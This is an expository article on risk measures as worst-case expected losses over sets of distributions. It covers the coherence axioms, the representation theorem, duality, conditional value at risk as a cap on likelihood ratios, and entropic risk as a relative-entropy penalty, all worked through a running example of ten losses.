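# Risk measures as worst-case expectations over divergence balls

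## Random losses, risk measures and sets of plausible distributions

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into one number. Banks use risk measures to decide how much capital to hold against a portfolio, insurers use them to set premiums, and statisticians use them to compare decisions whose bad outcomes are rare but large. The simplest risk measure is the average loss, which is 2 both for a sure loss of 2 and for a one-in-ten chance of losing 20. Most other risk measures were designed to distinguish between such losses.

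Calculating an expected loss requires probabilities, which come from past data or a model, and either may be wrong. A distributionally robust decision maker therefore specifies a set of plausible probability distributions and scores each decision by its expected loss under the worst of them.

Being cautious about large losses and being cautious about wrong probabilities often lead to the same number. For a wide class of risk measures, the value under one trusted distribution equals the worst expected loss over some set of distributions. For the best-known measures, that set can be described briefly.

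### Reweighting ten losses

A random loss L assigns a number to each possible outcome. Larger numbers are worse, and negative numbers are gains. The reference distribution P is the distribution the decision maker starts from. In data analysis it is usually the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each of n observed cases. E_P(L) denotes the expected loss under P.

The running example has ten equally likely outcomes with losses 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The losses add up to 20, so the mean is 2. Their squares add up to 132, so the variance is 13.2 − 4 = 9.2. The two largest losses, 5 and 10, account for three quarters of the total.

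Suppose the decision maker suspects that the sample was too kind. One alternative distribution Q doubles the probability of the two largest losses and pays for this by halving the probability of each zero:

| Loss | Number of outcomes | Probability of each under P | Likelihood ratio | Probability of each under Q | Contribution to the expected loss under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
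| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The expected loss rises from 2 to 3.5. The likelihood ratio w is the factor by which Q raises or lowers the probability that P gives to an outcome. It is never negative, and its average under P is 1 because the probabilities under Q add up to 1. Expected losses under Q are therefore weighted averages under P, with E_Q(L) = E_P(wL).

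Reweighting by a likelihood ratio can make an observed outcome more or less likely, but it cannot give probability to an outcome that has none under P. For example, no reweighting of the ten losses can produce a loss of 11. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) also surveys neighbourhoods built from the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability is moved between outcomes and how far. These neighbourhoods can therefore include losses absent from the data.

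A divergence measures how far Q lies from P. A φ-divergence is the average under P of φ(w), where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. If Q equals P, every ratio w is 1 and the divergence is 0. Because φ is convex, the divergence is never negative. Choosing φ(t) = t log t gives relative entropy, also known as KL divergence, which equals the average of log w under Q. For the Q in the table, it is 0.4 log 2 − 0.2 log 2, or about 0.139. Choosing φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence, which is 0.3 for the same Q. The two divergences are on different scales, so a radius that is small for one may be large for the other.

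An uncertainty set (often called an "ambiguity set" in the literature) is the set of alternative distributions the decision maker wants protection against. The worst-case expectation is the largest expected loss over that set. In the running example, it is 2 if the set contains only P and 3.5 if it contains P and Q. If the set contains every distribution on the ten outcomes, the worst-case expectation is 10, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the largest loss. A divergence ball contains every distribution within divergence r of P. It lies between the set containing only P and the set of all distributions, and a larger radius r means more caution.

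Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) means choosing the decision with the smallest worst-case expectation. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Early work mostly used sets like his, which contain every distribution with given moments. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so these sets include many that plentiful data would rule out. A ball around the empirical distribution avoids this because its radius can shrink towards zero as data accumulate.

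Such protection is useful in practice even when P is a decent estimate, because a decision chosen for looking best under P tends to look good partly due to errors in P. Operations researchers call this the optimiser's curse, and people in machine learning call it overfitting.

### The axioms

So far nothing restricts what may count as a risk measure. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and gave the name "coherent" to any measure that has them all. The reasons behind the properties are easiest to see if ρ(L) is a capital requirement, which is how Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, present it: ρ(L) is the smallest amount of cash that makes the position acceptable to a supervisor. (The finance papers write everything for net worth, so their signs are the reverse of those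 below.)

- Monotonicity: if L ≤ M in every outcome, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M). A position that never loses more than another should not need more capital. This sounds too obvious to state, but the mean plus one standard deviation violates it. A free ticket that wins 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays nothing has mean loss −1 and standard deviation 3, so it scores 2, while holding no ticket scores 0.
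- Shift rule: ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c for any constant c. A certain extra loss of 1 requires exactly 1 more in capital. The rule also makes the capital reading consistent, because adding ρ(L) in cash brings the score to ρ(L − ρ(L)) = 0.
- Scaling: ρ(kL) = kρ(L) for any k ≥ 0. Twice the position needs twice the capital, and switching from pounds to pence changes nothing but the units.
- Pooling, or subadditivity: ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M). Two positions held together should not need more capital than the two held apart. Otherwise a firm could cut its requirement by splitting itself into subsidiaries.

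Value at risk, the smallest loss level exceeded with probability at most α, is the industry standard but fails the pooling test. Take α = 0.1 and ten equally likely outcomes. Position A loses 1 in the first outcome only, and position B loses 1 in the second only. Each loses money with probability 0.1, so each has a value at risk of 0. Together they lose money with probability 0.2, so their combined value at risk is 1. A second defect, which Föllmer and Weber also stress, is that value at risk ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold. In the running example, value at risk at α = 0.1 is 5, and it would still be 5 if the largest loss were 10,000.

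Scaling is the one axiom of the four that people dispute. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, point to liquidity. Somebody who holds a thousand times as much of an asset may be unable to sell it without moving the price, so the risk can grow faster than the position. Föllmer and Weber also object to scaling, from the supervisor's side. Under a coherent measure, an acceptable position stays acceptable when multiplied by any factor, which they call questionable from a financial point of view.

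Föllmer and Schied therefore replaced scaling and pooling with one weaker requirement, convexity:

ρ(θL + (1 − θ)M) ≤ θρ(L) + (1 − θ)ρ(M) for θ between 0 and 1.

Convexity means that a mixture of two positions is no riskier than the weighted average of their separate risks. A risk measure is called convex if it satisfies monotonicity, the shift rule and convexity. Such a measure never penalizes diversification, but doubling a position may more than double its risk. The coherent measures are exactly the convex measures that also obey the scaling rule.

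### The representation theorem

None of the axioms mentions an alternative distribution. Sets of distributions nevertheless come out of them. Föllmer and Schied prove, for losses on a finite set of outcomes, that ρ is a convex risk measure exactly when there is a penalty c(Q) for each distribution Q, possibly infinite, such that

ρ(L) = sup over Q of { E_Q(L) − c(Q) }.

The supremum, written "sup", equals the maximum whenever a maximum exists. A convex risk measure is thus the largest value, in this sense, of the expected loss minus a penalty that depends on the distribution. For a coherent measure, the penalty can be chosen to take only the values 0 and infinity. Distributions with an infinite penalty then do not affect the supremum, those with penalty 0 form an uncertainty set, and ρ(L) is the worst-case expectation over that set. Artzner and colleagues proved this coherent version for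 finite sets of outcomes.

Föllmer and Weber interpret the distributions as plausible models of the world, to be taken "more or less seriously" depending on the penalty. They also liken the distributions to stress tests. Banking regulators arrived at a similar idea less formally. After the financial crisis, critics blamed value at risk for relying too heavily on one model of the past, so the revised Basel rules added a "stressed" value at risk, computed under alternative models that draw on periods of market turmoil.

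With a penalty, the risk score may not scale in proportion to the losses. If only P and the Q of the table are allowed, with c(P) = 0 and c(Q) = 2, the running example scores the larger of 2 and 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, which is 2. Doubling every loss changes the candidates to 4 and 7 − 2 = 5, so the score rises to 5, more than twice the original. Q was too implausible to affect the original score, but it determines the new one because its penalty did not grow with the losses. With c(Q) = 0, the score would exactly double, from 3.5 to 7.

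One direction of the theorem takes only a few lines to prove. Start from any penalty for which the supremum is finite, and check the axioms for a single Q first. If L ≤ M everywhere, then E_Q(L) − c(Q) ≤ E_Q(M) − c(Q), because an average cannot fall when every entry rises or stays put. Adding a constant to L adds the same constant to the average. And averages respect mixtures, so

E_Q(θL + (1 − θ)M) − c(Q) = θ(E_Q(L) − c(Q)) + (1 − θ)(E_Q(M) − c(Q)).

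The right-hand side is at most θρ(L) + (1 − θ)ρ(M), since ρ is the supremum over all distributions. That bound holds for every Q, so it holds for the supremum of the left-hand side, which is ρ(θL + (1 − θ)M), and ρ is therefore convex. Taking the supremum preserves monotonicity and the shift rule in the same way.

If the penalty is always either 0 or infinite, only the distributions with zero penalty matter. Multiplying L by k multiplies the expectation under each of them by k, so the scaling property holds. The pooling property holds too. Two positions assessed separately are each evaluated under their own worst distribution, but a pooled position is evaluated under a single distribution for both, so its risk is at most the sum of the separate risks.

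The converse, that every convex risk measure has such a form, is harder to prove. Roughly, the acceptable positions form a closed convex set, and a flat surface can separate that set from any unacceptable position. Monotonicity gives the surface's coefficients the same sign, so they can be rescaled into the probabilities of a distribution Q. The argument also shows that the smallest penalty that works is c(Q), the largest expected loss under Q of any position that ρ accepts. If ρ accepts a position with a large expected loss under Q, the penalty on Q is high and Q has little influence on ρ.

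With infinitely many outcomes, the theorem needs one more condition. For bounded losses, Föllmer and Schied require that when losses increase towards a limit, their risks converge to the risk of that limit. The condition holds automatically for a finite data set.

This result appeared in other fields before it appeared in finance. In *Convex Risk Measures*, Föllmer and Knispel trace the coherent axioms and the worst-case formula to Peter Huber's work on robust statistics, which uses the name "upper expectations". They also find convex measures, without the formula, in the actuarial literature on premiums. In economics, Gilboa and Schmeidler relaxed the standard axioms of rational choice in the late 1980s and derived a decision maker who maximises worst-case expected utility. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini later relaxed the axioms further and derived the version with a penalty. Several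 fields reached the same formula from different starting points, which is decent evidence that it does not depend on the particular features of bank capital.

### From a cap to a price

The theorem guarantees a set of distributions but gives no quick way to find the worst one. For a ball around n data points, the search runs over n probabilities at once. Duality makes it manageable by swapping a constraint for a price. Write D(Q) for the divergence of Q from P. Then

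max of E_Q(L) subject to D(Q) ≤ r = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ max over Q of { E_Q(L) − λ(D(Q) − r) } ].

The left side maximizes the expected loss over distributions Q whose divergence is at most r. The right side allows any Q, but subtracts λ for each unit of divergence above r and adds λ for each unit below r. For a Q inside the ball, this adjustment is never negative, so every λ ≥ 0 gives an upper bound on the left side. The equation is useful because the smallest of these bounds equals the left side.

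Two conditions are enough for that. The problem must be concave, which holds here because the expected loss is linear in Q and a φ-divergence is convex in Q. The constraint must also have slack, meaning that some distribution has a divergence strictly below r, as P does whenever r > 0. Without concavity, even the best multiplier can leave a gap.

The running example shows the mechanism if the search is confined to mixtures of P and Q. Move a fraction s of the way from P to Q. The expected loss is 2 + 1.5s and the chi-square divergence is 0.3s². A cap of r = 0.075 allows s up to 0.5, so the capped maximum is 2.75. (The whole ball contains slightly worse distributions; staying on one line keeps the sums short.) Now remove the cap and charge a price instead. For a given λ the best choice is s = 2.5/λ, which leaves a value of

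2 + 1.875/λ + 0.075λ.

Setting λ = 4 gives about 2.77, λ = 10 gives about 2.94, and the minimum, at λ = 5, is 2.75, as expected. (Below λ = 1.25 the formula would require negative probabilities, but the minimizing λ is well above that.) The minimizing λ is also the rate at which the worst-case expectation grows with the cap: near this cap, each extra 0.001 of permitted divergence raises it by about 0.005. The slack condition ensures that some finite λ attains the minimum. If r = 0, the value becomes 2 + 1.875/λ, which approaches the correct answer of 2 as λ grows but never reaches it.

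For the common divergences, calculus solves the inner maximum over distributions in a full ball. This leaves a minimisation over λ and, in some cases, one further number that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, so there are only one or two unknowns whether the problem began with ten probabilities or ten million. The gain is larger still in DRO, where the decision maker also minimises over decisions. Before the swap, the problem is a minimum over decisions of a maximum over distributions, which is awkward to compute. Afterwards, both outer operations are minimisations, so an algorithm can adjust the decision and λ together.

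The equivalence also helps people judge whether a risk measure's parameter is reasonable. A tail fraction or a degree of risk aversion is hard to argue about in the abstract, but the corresponding set of distributions describes what might go wrong. For example, conditional value at risk at α = 0.05, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, is the largest expected loss over every distribution that makes no outcome more than twenty times as likely as P does. A colleague who knows the business can judge whether a twentyfold increase is absurd or whether one already happened last year.

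## Conditional value at risk as a cap on likelihood ratios

A cap of 20 on likelihood ratios corresponds to the worst 5% of outcomes because 20 is 1/0.05. In general, a cap of 1/α corresponds to the worst fraction α of outcomes, and the proof is short. Defining "the worst 5%" takes more care when no cutoff puts exactly 5% of the probability in the tail.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest loss level exceeded with probability at most α. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the tail that begins at that level. Common choices of α are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. At α = 0.2, the running example has a VaR of 2, since losses exceed 2 with probability 0.2 and exceed any lower level with probability at least 0.3. The two largest losses make up the worst 20%, so CVaR is (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5. Unlike VaR, CVaR depends on the size of the tail losses. Changing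 the largest loss from 10 to 10,000 would raise CVaR to 5,002.5 but leave VaR at 2.

At α = 0.25 the worst quarter consists of two and a half outcomes. VaR is still 2, and the loss of 2 is an atom, meaning a single loss level with positive probability. Averaging only the losses above 2 gives 7.5 but covers 20% of the probability. Averaging the losses of 2 and above gives about 5.67 but covers 30%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, split the atom instead. They count just enough of it to fill the tail, which here is half:

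(0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.25 = 6.4.

The split is needed because the simpler definitions violate the pooling axiom. Take again the positions A and B, which each lose 1 in a different one of ten outcomes. At α = 0.1 each has a VaR of 0, so averaging all losses at or above VaR includes all ten outcomes and gives 0.1. Held together they have a VaR of 1, and the same average is 1, five times the sum of the separate scores. CVaR with the split is 1 for A, 1 for B and 1 for the pair. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR can violate the axiom too.

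Acerbi and Tasche (2001) point out in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the competing definitions of CVaR mostly agree when losses are continuous. ("Expected shortfall" is another name for CVaR, though some writers have used it for other variants.) The definitions can differ on a finite data set, because its empirical distribution consists entirely of atoms.

Splitting also keeps CVaR steady when α changes slightly. Lowering α from 0.2 to 0.199 raises the VaR of the running example from 2 to 5, but raises CVaR only from 7.5 to about 7.51. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR always varies continuously with α. They call the instability of VaR "distressing" in a measure on which enormous sums of money may depend.

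### The proof

Let the uncertainty set contain every distribution Q whose likelihood ratio w never exceeds 1/α. At α = 0.2, no outcome may become more than five times as likely as it is under P. Take any Q in the set and any number t, and write (L − t)+ for the excess of the loss over t, which is zero when the loss is below t. Then

E_Q(L) = t + E_P[w(L − t)]
≤ t + E_P[w(L − t)+]
≤ t + E_P[(L − t)+]/α.

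The first line holds because w averages 1 under P, so subtracting t inside the expectation and adding it back outside changes nothing. The second line replaces negative values of L − t with zero, which cannot lower the expectation because w is never negative. The third replaces w with its largest permitted value. The final expression does not depend on Q, so for every t it is an upper bound on the worst-case expectation.

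Q attains the bound if both inequalities hold with equality. The first does if w is 0 wherever the loss is below t, and the second does if w is 1/α, its maximum, wherever the loss is above t. The probabilities under Q must also add up to 1, which determines the values t can take.

Setting t equal to VaR works. Losses above VaR have probability at most α under P, so at maximum weight they have probability at most 1 under Q. Outcomes exactly at VaR take whatever probability is left over. They can do so without breaking the cap, because losses at or above VaR have probability at least α under P. The expected loss under this Q is the average over the worst fraction α, with the atom split as before. That average is CVaR, and so

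CVaR(L) = max of E_Q(L) over all Q with w ≤ 1/α = min over t of { t + E_P[(L − t)+]/α }.

*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) introduced the formula with the minimum over t and proved it by calculus. The slope of the expression in t is 1 − P(L > t)/α, which is negative when P(L > t) is greater than α and positive when it is less. The first proof assumed a distribution without atoms, which was awkward for a method meant to run on samples, and the 2002 paper removed that assumption.

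In the running example at α = 0.2, the formula gives the following values:

| t | Average excess over t | t + average excess / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

Every t from 2 to 5 gives the minimum, 7.5. Because no loss lies between 2 and 5, raising t by 1 within this range adds 1 to the first term and lowers the average excess by 0.2, which lowers the second term by 0.2/0.2 = 1. In general, the minimising values form a closed interval whose lower end is VaR, and this interval is often a single point.

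The worst-case distribution at α = 0.2 gives probability 0.5 to the loss of 5, probability 0.5 to the loss of 10, and zero to the other eight outcomes. At α = 0.25 the cap is 4, so the two largest losses get probability 0.4 each and the loss of 2 gets the remaining 0.2. Its likelihood ratio is 2, half the cap, because half of its original probability is in the tail. If several outcomes share the threshold loss, the leftover probability can be split among them in more than one way, so the worst-case distribution need not be unique.

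CVaR moves from the mean loss to the largest loss as α falls. At α = 1 the cap is 1, so Q must equal P and CVaR is the mean. At any α up to 0.1 the cap is at least 10, so Q can put all its probability on the largest of the ten losses, and CVaR equals that loss. CVaR is coherent because it is a worst-case expectation over a fixed set of distributions.

The cap can also be written as a φ-divergence ball. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* (Mo, Qi and Liu, 2020) uses a function φ that is 0 for likelihood ratios between 0 and 1/α and infinite for larger ones. Every distribution that respects the cap then has divergence 0 and every other distribution has infinite divergence, so the ball is the same for every radius. In the dual problem, the optimal multiplier λ is 0, which leaves only t, the multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1.

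### Choosing a decision and a threshold together

The formula makes CVaR easy to calculate for one loss, but so does sorting the losses. The formula is much more useful for choosing among decisions, because the outcomes that CVaR averages, the worst 5%, change with the decision.

Let L(x) be the random loss from decision x, and define

F(x, t) = t + E_P[(L(x) − t)+]/α.

For a fixed x, the minimum over t is the CVaR of that decision. Minimising over x and t together therefore finds the decision with the smallest CVaR without having to locate a quantile first. The minimising t is itself a quantile.

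F is also convex in x and t together if the loss in every outcome is a convex function of x, as it is for a portfolio, where the loss is linear in the holdings. In that case L(x) − t is convex in x and t. Its positive part is the larger of L(x) − t and zero, which is convex because the larger of two convex functions is convex. Averaging over outcomes and adding t preserve convexity. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, so an algorithm that keeps reducing F will not get stuck at a portfolio that is only locally best. By contrast, Rockafellar and Uryasev cite earlier work in which VaR, calculated from scenarios, had many local minima as the portfolio varied.

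On n samples the problem becomes simpler still. Introduce one extra variable u_i for each sample and minimise

t + (u_1 + … + u_n)/(αn)

subject to u_i ≥ 0 and u_i ≥ L_i(x) − t, where L_i(x) is the loss from decision x in sample i. Each u_i settles at the excess of that loss over t, because a larger value would only raise the objective. If the losses are linear in x and the limits on x are linear too, this is a linear programme, and standard software can solve it with thousands of variables. The samples may come from any distribution.

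The same method handles limits on risk. A fund may want the highest expected return with CVaR at most 6. CVaR meets that limit exactly when F(x, t) is at most 6 for some t, so the optimiser can search for t and the portfolio together. Rockafellar and Uryasev extend this to several tail fractions at once, each with its own limit and its own t. All of this applies to a single decision, and in a sequence of decisions, a plan that minimises CVaR today may no longer do so tomorrow.

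Rockafellar and Uryasev tested the linear programme on a problem they could also solve another way. They modelled the monthly returns on the S&P 500, long-term US government bonds and small-company stocks as jointly normal, and required an expected return of 1.1% a month. For normal losses, CVaR is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so among portfolios with exactly this expected return, the one with the smallest variance also has the smallest CVaR. That portfolio held 45.2% in the S&P 500, 11.6% in bonds and 43.2% in small-company stocks, and its CVaR at α = 0.05 was 11.59% of its value.

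They then ran the linear programme on between 1,000 and 20,000 simulated months. With 20,000 pseudo-random draws at α = 0.05, it gave a CVaR of 11.72%, about 1% above the benchmark in relative terms. Quasi-random draws, which cover the distribution more evenly, gave 11.58%. The holdings were less accurate. With 5,000 pseudo-random draws, the programme put 58.0% in the S&P 500 and only 6.6% in bonds, yet its estimate of CVaR was within 0.6% of the benchmark. Rockafellar and Uryasev observe that CVaR hardly responds to changes in the holdings near the best portfolio. The test is therefore good evidence that the programme finds a portfolio with nearly minimal risk, but weaker evidence that it recovers a particular portfolio.

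When returns are normal, CVaR is unnecessary because minimising the variance gives the same answer. The paper's other test used shares and options on two Japanese companies, and a normal distribution fitted their one-day losses badly. Adjusting the best single position cut CVaR at α = 0.05 by 82%, and adjusting four positions together cut it by 98%. These figures appear to come from the same scenarios that Rockafellar and Uryasev used to choose the hedges, so they probably overstate how well the method works. One of the single-position hedges shows how misleading VaR can be. Its VaR was negative, meaning that it would gain at least a certain amount with probability 0.95, but its average loss in the remaining 5% of cases was nearly six times that amount.

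### Every subgroup above a given size

CVaR can be useful even to someone who trusts P completely. Suppose P describes a population and a subgroup makes up a share p of it. The average loss within the subgroup is the expected loss after multiplying the probability of each member by 1/p and that of everyone else by 0. If p is at least α, this likelihood ratio never exceeds the cap of 1/α. CVaR at α is therefore an upper bound on the average loss of every subgroup with a share of at least α, even if nobody has identified the subgroup or recorded who belongs to it.

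For example, if the CVaR of some measure of harm to a hospital's patients is 7.5 at α = 0.2, then no group made up of a fifth of the patients has an average harm above 7.5. This holds whether the group is defined by age, postcode, both, or a trait that nobody measured. A smaller group may have a higher average. If harm is never negative, a tenth of the patients can average up to 15, twice the CVaR.

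Membership can be partly random as well. A distribution Q respects the cap exactly when P is a mixture αQ + (1 − α)R for some other distribution R. Solving for R gives it a likelihood ratio of (1 − αw)/(1 − α), which is non-negative exactly when w is at most 1/α. So the uncertainty set contains precisely the possible compositions of a subpopulation with share α. (The same bound applies to quantilizers, decision rules that pick at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions.)

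Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, give a more concrete description for m equally likely cases when α = k/m for a whole number k. Every distribution under the cap is a weighted average of uniform distributions over groups of k cases. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest component, so the uniform distribution over one of these groups attains the worst-case expectation. In the running example with k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs, and CVaR is the average loss of the worst pair.

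Artzner and colleagues had proposed a similar measure, the "worst conditional expectation", which is the largest average loss over all events with probability greater than α. They proved that it is coherent, but Rockafellar and Uryasev considered it impractical because it is computable only in narrow circumstances. By allowing part of an atom into the tail, CVaR replaces a search over events with a search over the single number t.

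CVaR's protection can be excessive for somebody who knows which groups matter. Chen and colleagues also describe group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the largest average loss over a given list of groups. Suppose the ten outcomes belong to ten people who live in pairs. The people who lose 10 and 5 each live with somebody who loses nothing, and no other pair averages more than 1. The largest household average is then 5, but CVaR at α = 0.2 is 7.5 because it averages the two largest losses even though they fall in different households.

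Luck widens the gap. If everyone has the same one-in-ten chance of losing 10, any large group defined in advance has an average loss of about 1, but CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10, because the worst tenth consists of the people who were unlucky. Mo and colleagues avoid this pessimism in their work on medical treatment. They let the likelihood ratio depend only on a patient's recorded characteristics, and they apply it to the expected benefit of treatment for patients with those characteristics. Their worst case can contain more elderly patients, for instance, but it cannot give extra weight to those who happened to respond badly. However, their method does not protect groups that differ in unrecorded ways.

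### The price in data

With n samples, only the largest αn or so losses determine the average, and the others only help to locate the start of the tail. In the running example at α = 0.2, CVaR stays at 7.5 however the eight smaller losses change, as long as none of them exceeds 5.

In the portfolio test, 1,000 draws at α = 0.01 left ten in the tail. The resulting CVaR was 5.1% below the benchmark with pseudo-random draws and 8.2% below it with quasi-random draws, the largest errors for either method. The pseudo-random error is about the size one should expect, since the standard large-sample formula gives a standard error of roughly 6% of CVaR for normal losses with this mean and variance. With 20,000 draws, 200 of them in the tail, the errors fell to 0.2% and 0.6%, respectively.

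All fifteen quasi-random estimates were below the benchmark. The optimiser's curse may explain part of this, because the programme chooses the portfolio and threshold that minimise CVaR on the sampled draws. The minimised CVaR is therefore likely to be somewhat too low as a forecast, and evaluating the chosen portfolio on fresh samples would give a fairer figure.

For normal losses, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 puts ten times as many draws in the tail but reduces the standard error only slightly, to about 4% of CVaR for 1,000 draws. This is because the worst tenth of a normal distribution is more spread out than the worst hundredth. CVaR is harder to estimate for heavy-tailed losses, where the spread typically grows further out in the tail, so a small α leaves few observations and they vary widely.

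Estimating CVaR takes far fewer observations if we assume a shape for the distribution. If losses are normal, CVaR at α = 0.05 is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations, and every observation helps to estimate those two quantities. But the estimate is reliable only if the assumption is accurate, and in machine learning, according to *Learning with CVaR-based feedback* (2020), people typically know virtually nothing about the distribution of the loss. A small α also makes training by stochastic gradients less efficient, since most examples in a batch fall below the threshold and contribute nothing to the model's update.

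### What the cap leaves out

Reweighting cannot make an outcome possible if P assigns it probability zero, so CVaR on the ten losses never exceeds 10, however small α is. Similarly, a bank that calculates CVaR from a decade without a crisis measures only the worst days of that decade. Mo and colleagues explicitly make the corresponding assumption that the patients to whom a treatment rule will apply are of kinds that also occur in the training data. When such an assumption fails, adding hypothetical scenarios to P can fix the problem, but reducing α cannot.

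The cap also treats every distribution inside the set alike, and it can allow large shifts of probability while excluding small ones. At α = 0.2, Q can assign zero probability to eight of the ten outcomes. But if an event has probability 0.001 under P and its true probability is 0.006, the true distribution lies outside the set, although only half a percentage point of probability has moved. Which error is more likely depends on where P came from. If its small probabilities were estimated from sparse data, a sixfold error in one of them is probably more likely than the disappearance of 80% of all outcomes.

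Protection against a whole set of shifts can therefore be harmful under the shift that occurs. Mo and colleagues showed this in a simulation using a related uncertainty set, which limits the average squared likelihood ratio instead of the largest ratio. They fitted a standard and a robust treatment rule to one normally distributed patient population, then shifted the population mean in various directions while staying within the uncertainty set. They scored each rule by its shortfall from the best linear rule for the new population, as a percentage of what that rule achieves. The robust rule's shortfall was 85 percentage points smaller than the standard rule's under the most favourable shift and 37 points larger under the least favourable.

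They then used 50 patients from the new population to choose the size of the set. With this size, the robust rule's results ranged from 1.7 points behind the standard rule to 82 points ahead. The patients' data gave some information about which of the permitted shifts had occurred, which the set itself does not contain.

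## Entropic risk as a price on relative entropy

The cap behind CVaR admits some distributions without penalty and excludes the rest. A penalty that grows with the distance from P is more gradual, and if relative entropy measures that distance, the worst case has a simple closed formula. Economists had long used the same formula for people who trust P completely, which raises the question of whether caution about losses and distrust of probabilities are different attitudes.

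Write KL(Q,P) for the relative entropy of Q to P, which is the average of log w under Q. For a price λ > 0, entropic risk is

ρ_λ(L) = λ log E_P[exp(L/λ)],

and the Donsker-Varadhan identity, named after two mathematicians who published it in the 1970s, states that

λ log E_P[exp(L/λ)] = max over Q of { E_Q(L) − λKL(Q,P) }.

Entropic risk is therefore a convex risk measure whose penalty c(Q) is λKL(Q,P).

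### Tilting the ten losses

The proof starts from a guess at the worst distribution. Let Q* multiply the probability of each outcome by

w* = exp(L/λ) / E_P[exp(L/λ)].

The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This reweighting is called exponential tilting. (With rewards in place of losses, it also describes the ideal result of fine-tuning a language model under a relative-entropy penalty.) Taking logarithms and multiplying by λ gives

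L = ρ_λ(L) + λ log w*.

Now take the expectation of both sides under any Q and subtract λKL(Q,P), which is λE_Q(log w):

E_Q(L) − λKL(Q,P) = ρ_λ(L) − λE_Q[log(w/w*)] = ρ_λ(L) − λKL(Q,Q*).

The last step holds because w/w* is the likelihood ratio of Q to Q*. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the left-hand side is at most ρ_λ(L), with equality only when Q is Q*. This proves the identity and shows that the worst-case distribution is unique, which it need not be for CVaR. The argument assumes that E_P[exp(L/λ)] is finite. Any Q that gives positive probability to an event with probability zero under P can be ignored, because its relative entropy with respect to P is infinite.

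For the running example at λ = 5, the tilted distribution looks like this:

| Loss | Number of outcomes | exp(L/5) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of each under Q* | Contribution to the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.052 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.22 | 0.63 | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.077 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.72 | 1.41 | 0.141 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1 | 7.39 | 3.84 | 0.384 | 3.84 |

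The average of exp(L/5) is about 1.926, so entropic risk is 5 log 1.926, or about 3.28. The other side of the identity gives the same number. Q* has an expected loss of about 4.89 and a relative entropy of about 0.32. Multiplying the relative entropy by 5 gives a penalty of about 1.61, and 4.89 − 1.61 = 3.28.

The term λKL(Q,Q*) is the amount by which Q's value falls below the maximum. The distribution from the first worked table, which doubled the probability of the two largest losses, has an expected loss of 3.5 and a relative entropy of 0.139. Its value is 3.5 − 0.69 = 2.81, which is 0.47 below the maximum. The worst distribution for CVaR at α = 0.2 has a higher expected loss of 7.5, but its relative entropy is log 5, or 1.61, so its value after the penalty is 7.5 − 8.05 = −0.55. P has no penalty, so its value is its expected loss of 2.

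Unlike the cap, tilting never reduces a probability to zero. Melo (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, draws a similar contrast for people who must pay for information and distrust their prior beliefs. Under some divergences, and under the cap that produces CVaR, their worst-case beliefs can assign zero probability to some states of the world.

The tilted probabilities also measure how sensitive entropic risk is to each loss. Raising the largest loss from 10 to 10.1 raises entropic risk by about 0.038, because that outcome has a tilted probability of 0.384. To reduce entropic risk, an algorithm can therefore average the gradients of the individual losses, weighted by their tilted probabilities.

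Sometimes P is too complicated to calculate the average of exp(L/λ) directly. Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2019), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Bayes*, consider the case where P is a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of an unknown parameter given the data. They maximise over a smaller family of distributions whose expectations are easy to calculate. This gives a lower bound on entropic risk, and by the proof above the gap is λKL(Q,Q*) for the best Q in the family. If one instead approximates the posterior first and then chooses a decision, the approximation tends to fit the posterior's main peak, which may matter little for the decision.

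### Relative entropy as a supremum

The identity can also be turned round to give a formula for relative entropy. Fix Q, set λ = 1 and put any bounded function f of the outcome in place of the loss. Since the maximum is at least as large as the value at Q,

log E_P[exp(f)] ≥ E_Q(f) − KL(Q,P), and so KL(Q,P) ≥ E_Q(f) − log E_P[exp(f)].

Choosing f = log w makes the two sides equal. E_Q(log w) is the relative entropy by definition, and the other term is log E_P(w) = log 1 = 0. Hence

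KL(Q,P) = sup over f of { E_Q(f) − log E_P[exp(f)] }.

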